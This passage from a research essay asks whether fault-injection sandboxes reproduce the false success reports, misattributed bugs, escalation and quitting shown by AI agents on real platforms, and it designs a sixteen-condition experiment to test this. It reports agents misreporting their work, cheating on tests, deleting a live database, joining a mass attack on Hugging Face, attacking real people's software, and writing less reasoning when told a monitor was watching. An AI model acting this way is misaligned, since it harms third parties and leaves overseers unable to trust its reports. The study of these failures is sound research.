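There is little evidence that repeated failure itself changes how an agent behaves. A goal like reducing global poverty has no test that keeps failing, so a Village agent can build a website about benefits and consider the week a success. Village agents can also write to a help desk, and the ImpossibleBench results suggest that a way out reduces cheating by itself. Village agents do take shortcuts, even without selection. Tekofsky reports that the only checkmates in the chess tournament came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves.

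Gemini 2.5 Pro is another problem for the hypothesis because it fell into despair over an ordinary T-shirt shop. The staff suggest that working as a persistent agent may itself be impossible for Gemini, which could explain the despair. But Gemini remains a counterexample because nobody was selecting it for success either.

Ozer and Nti's shutdown threat is the closest thing to an experiment on this question, and it did not increase cheating, which occurred at a rate of 67% with the threat and 68% without pressure. However, a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for real selection. Developers also reward models for success during training, and habits learned then could persist in the Village even if nobody there scores the models' work.

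## Do injected faults reproduce what happens on real platforms?

Injected faults reproduce only part of what happens on real platforms. When researchers break an agent's tools, the agent often reports false success, much as the Village's agents did. Tests have also produced something like the Village's quitting and escalation. But nobody seems to have run a controlled test of misattribution, which is behind most of the Village's best-known episodes. Researchers usually inject faults that are external, so an agent that blames the tool is right.

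### Two weeks of trouble or one broken call

| Feature | Village and shops | Typical fault-injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failure | Often disputed, and many "bugs" were misclicks | Known, and outside the agent |
| Feedback | Often a page that does not change | Usually an error message or a wrong value |
| Duration | From one click to two weeks | One tool call, or one short task |
| Memory | Notes from weeks or months of work | Usually none |
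| Other agents | Many, in a shared chat | Usually none |
| Real consequences | Customers' money, strangers' inboxes | None |
| Access to help | A help desk in the Village, staff in the shops | Usually nobody |

The most important difference is what causes the failures. An agent that blamed the platform for every failure would appear to diagnose problems well in most fault-injection tests, because the researchers had deliberately broken something. In the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed the platform in roughly this way and was usually wrong.

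The tests may produce so few extreme reactions because they are short. Vending-Bench is also a simulation, but its runs last for hundreds or thousands of messages, which was long enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to go from misreading a delivery date to emailing the FBI. A simulation can therefore produce an escalation as strange as any on a real platform, but a test that ends a few steps after one timeout probably won't.

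### Four behaviours, one clear match

| Behaviour | Has a controlled test produced it? | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| False success report | Yes | Guo and colleagues' agents hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks |
| Misattribution | Apparently not tried | Kraishan's agents treated 26.8% of good results as a problem |
| Escalation | Something similar | In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around a barrier in 64% of runs |
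| Quitting | Something similar | Network errors cut Kara and colleagues' WebArena runs from 12.6 steps to 3.2 |

False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 435 reports that coding agents gave developers in real projects. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record of the work did not support. This figure is not directly comparable with Guo and colleagues' 62.5%, because a long report counts even if only one detail in it is false. It also does not separate out the false claims that followed a tool failure.

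Agents can produce misleading reports because they skipped part of the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Without a comparison group of runs with no injected faults, researchers would mistake this behavior for an effect of the fault.

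Even field data give a poor estimate of how often agents misattribute failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users have described. In 10.3% of them the agent misrepresented what it had done, in 3.2% the state of its environment, and in 3.1% its tools or capabilities. An agent that calls a working button broken would belong in one of the last two groups, but so would an agent that claims to have an email tool it lacks. The percentages are also shares of user complaints, so they leave out false bug reports that users believed.

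### Rebuilding incidents offline

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sandbox can reproduce harm from real deployments. The team built 108 offline versions of 96 reported incidents. Each version contained the hazard reported as the cause, and nearly all had a matched control that removed only this hazard. For the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database at Replit, the hazard was a test suite that used the live site's database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but never in the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

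Across all incidents, five current models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The models reproduced 57 of the 108 versions at least once. The researchers then reproduced another 39 by running older or weaker models or by correcting the simulation, bringing the total to 96, or 89%.

This is encouraging for sandboxes, although most of these hazards were not tool failures. An agent's attempt to recover from an error escalated into the harm in only two of the 199 qualifying incidents. Of the five models, only GPT-5.6-luna reproduced such a case. It did so in 17% of its sessions, which is probably one session out of six, since each version was run three times. The collection also includes only incidents where an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, so a week wasted on imaginary bugs would probably not qualify.

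The failed attempts can guide anyone who wants to reproduce the Village. Three incidents recurred only after Wang and colleagues gave the agent more turns. Twenty-three recurred, without any change, in older or weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B. If a current model does not overreact to a dead button, the sandbox may be unrealistic or the model may be better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so researchers should test Gemini 2.5 Pro as well. Twelve incidents never recurred, and the reports for seven of them gave the harmful command but little of what the agent had read before it. The Village's odder episodes probably depend even more on what came before.

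In one of the rebuilt incidents, a group of agents escalated. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests, some with impossible tasks, organised on a message board nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. To rebuild it, Wang and colleagues put 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board.

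Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for it on the board, the first of them 62 seconds after the run began. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so nobody answered the requests.

The agents seem to have made the requests because they were both blocked and aware of a channel for asking. This also matters for the shops and the charging dock, since an agent can ask for help only through channels it has been given or can find. The requests were sensible, and nothing in the experiment resembled an email to the FBI.

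### The limits of a village of one-offs

Tekofsky calls the Village's events an existence proof, which is enough for some purposes. They showed that a language model would publish a plea for help over a T-shirt shop, which a developer might have doubted before July 2025. But the Village has one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with one memory, so the model's tens of thousands of messages are closer to one long observation than to many independent ones.

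A small experiment shows how much the agents influence each other. In a contest to play as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating and others copied them. When the staff repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had landed on. The staff have also let single agents pursue other Village goals alone, and these were typically about as effective as the whole group. That comparison covers only results, so it doesn't show whether an agent working alone blames its computer less often.

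Some of the evidence is missing because of how the staff run the project. In the summer of 2025, they stepped in when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they could not overcome, so we can't tell from the record how long those agents would have stayed stuck. The staff also retire agents that cannot use the tools, as they did with Grok 4, and they eventually removed o3 for spreading false information. Later agents look better partly because the staff removed some of the worst ones.

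The Village also requires agents to click on-screen buttons, which the early 2025 models were particularly bad at. Tekofsky expects agents that struggle with buttons to do better through an API, so misclicks may be a much smaller share of failures when a business connects its agent directly to the shop's server.

### When the agent suspects a test

An injected fault is a poor imitation of a real one if the agent recognises that it was planted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported some results from its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

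A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither need change what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic examined the model's internal states in its own audits of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices would have differed without that awareness, so they could make the model look better or worse than it is.

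An agent could behave better after a fault if it suspects a test. If it thinks someone broke the "Publish" button to see what it would do, it has a good reason to check the public shop page and report honestly. It might also keep trying if it assumes the problem can be solved. The sandbox would then underestimate how often agents report false success or quit on real websites. Claude Fable 5.2 became more cautious when it suspected a set-up in the vending simulation, although its caution cost it money.

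Believing that a platform is simulated could also make an agent behave worse. If the shop is imaginary, nobody loses anything when the agent says that a T-shirt is on sale, and an agent that expects a simple grader may think a confident answer scores best. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe a much more serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with its security test. In simulated repeats, it often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So the belief in a simulation may have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

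Injected faults pose a separate problem for studying misattribution. An agent that suspects a test can blame every misclick on researchers breaking the page. Researchers in a fault-injection test really do sabotage the computer, whereas Gemini only imagined its "hostile, intelligent adversary" in the Village.

Agents working on real websites can also suspect they are being tested. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents often assumed they were in training or a test, and on 31 December Gemini 3 Pro described the day as taking place "in this simulation". Agents' suspicion may therefore differ less between sandboxes and real platforms than one would expect.

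I would not expect researchers to solve this by reading the agents' reasoning.

凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. As a better method, researchers could run the same fault in a simulated shop and in a small real one that they own, with a few dollars at stake, and compare how often the agents report false success. If the rates match, the agents' suspicion that they are being tested probably has little effect on this behaviour, or is equally strong in both shops.

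### An experiment with sixteen conditions

To find out what causes the Village's episodes, an experiment has to vary separately the factors that occur together there. The four that matter most are whether the fault is external or the agent's own, whether the failure is explicit or silent, whether the agent's memory is fresh or full of failures, and whether the agent works alone or in a group. Testing every combination takes 16 conditions.

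The agent's own mistake is the hardest part to arrange, because shifting the agent's clicks creates another external fault. Claude Opus 4's overlong store name suggests a way around this. Each agent would open a shop and choose its name, with the maximum length given on a help page but not on the form. The experiment would use only runs in which the agent enters a name of 21 to 60 characters without opening the help page. When the agent presses "Create store", the website would randomly assign the run to an experimental condition.

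| | Explicit error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| External fault: the limit is 60 characters, but saving is broken | "Server error, store not created" | The button does nothing |
| Agent's own mistake: the limit is 20 characters | "Name too long" | The button does nothing |

In the right-hand column, both pages look the same until the agent investigates. It can open the help page or try a shorter name. The shorter name works only if length was the problem. In every condition, the help page also links to an older form that accepts the original name, so the agent always has a permitted option.

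Researchers could use notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the merch contest as the failure-filled memory. In the group conditions, the agent shares a chat with three others, one of which has already reported that the website is broken. Researchers should count only one agent's result per group, because agents that read each other's messages are not independent.

The outcomes need definitions before the first run:

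- A false success report is a final message that the shop is open when the website's database contains no such shop.
- Misattribution means that the agent blames the website for the overlong name, or blames its own input when saving is broken. "I don't know why it failed" is not misattribution.
- Escalation is any request for help, alarm or unauthorised workaround. Reviewers who do not know the condition should record these separately, and note whether a request names the failure and asks for something the agent cannot do itself.
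- Quitting means that the agent stops, or takes 20 steps without trying anything new, before it has tried the older form.

Some runs also need a working button, to measure how often agents make false reports anyway. Suppose that the rate is 5% with a working button and 15% with a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

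The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the two rates vary by luck, and the last term is the square of the difference to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives about 140. Many tests are far smaller. Wang and colleagues calculate that a behaviour absent from 15 runs could still have a true rate of about 20%.

With 18 runs in each of the sixteen conditions, researchers can test each factor by comparing 144 runs with 144 others, for instance those with a fresh memory and those with a full one. Sixteen conditions therefore do not require sixteen times as many runs. Another 144 runs with a working button bring the total to 432. Detecting a combined effect of the same size, such as bug-filled notes doing more damage after a silent failure than after an explicit one, would take about four times as many faulty runs.

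If fresh agents working alone make more false reports when the save button is broken than when it works, failing platforms cause false reports. If the overlong name has the same effect, being blocked causes them, whether the fault is the website's or the agent's. And if Gemini's notes make agents blame the website for failures caused by their own overlong names, memory can produce the misattribution seen in the Village even when the platform works.

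### Replaying the Village from just before a failure

Researchers can also start from real episodes. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. A log of scaffold changes helps distinguish changes in an agent from changes in its instructions. Researchers have to apply for access.

The simplest use is to count misclicks. For each bug an agent reported, a researcher can check where it clicked against the screenshot. A random sample of 400 reports would estimate the share caused by wrong input to within about 5 percentage points. This would test Adam's judgement that the agents were usually to blame.

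In a replay, the researcher rebuilds the agent's input from just after a failed click and asks the same model for its next step several times. The researcher then changes one thing in that input, such as removing the bug list from the agent's notes or adding that the click landed to the left of the button, and asks again. If Gemini stops reporting a bug after one of these changes, but not after an irrelevant note of the same length is added, that is good evidence of what caused the report.

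Wang and colleagues did this with 208 harmful sessions from their own simulations. In 118 of them, at least one change removed most of the harm. Only 14 were slips that the same model seldom repeated from the same starting point.

A replay of the Village would be less exact. The dataset leaves out the exact prompts, though AI Digest may give them to vetted researchers, and the scaffold's code is not public. Some screenshots and all detected passwords are blacked out. The websites have also changed since then, so unless somebody rebuilds the pages, a replay can show the agent's next step but not what it would do over the following two weeks. The daily summaries cannot replace the screenshots, because the model that wrote them had no access to what happened inside the computer sessions.

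Nobody seems to have published a study based on the dataset yet, although Binksmith has suggested asking which agents over-report success the most. Replays also need the original model, so they have to be run before its developer shuts it down. Agents sometimes leave the Village because of such a shutdown.
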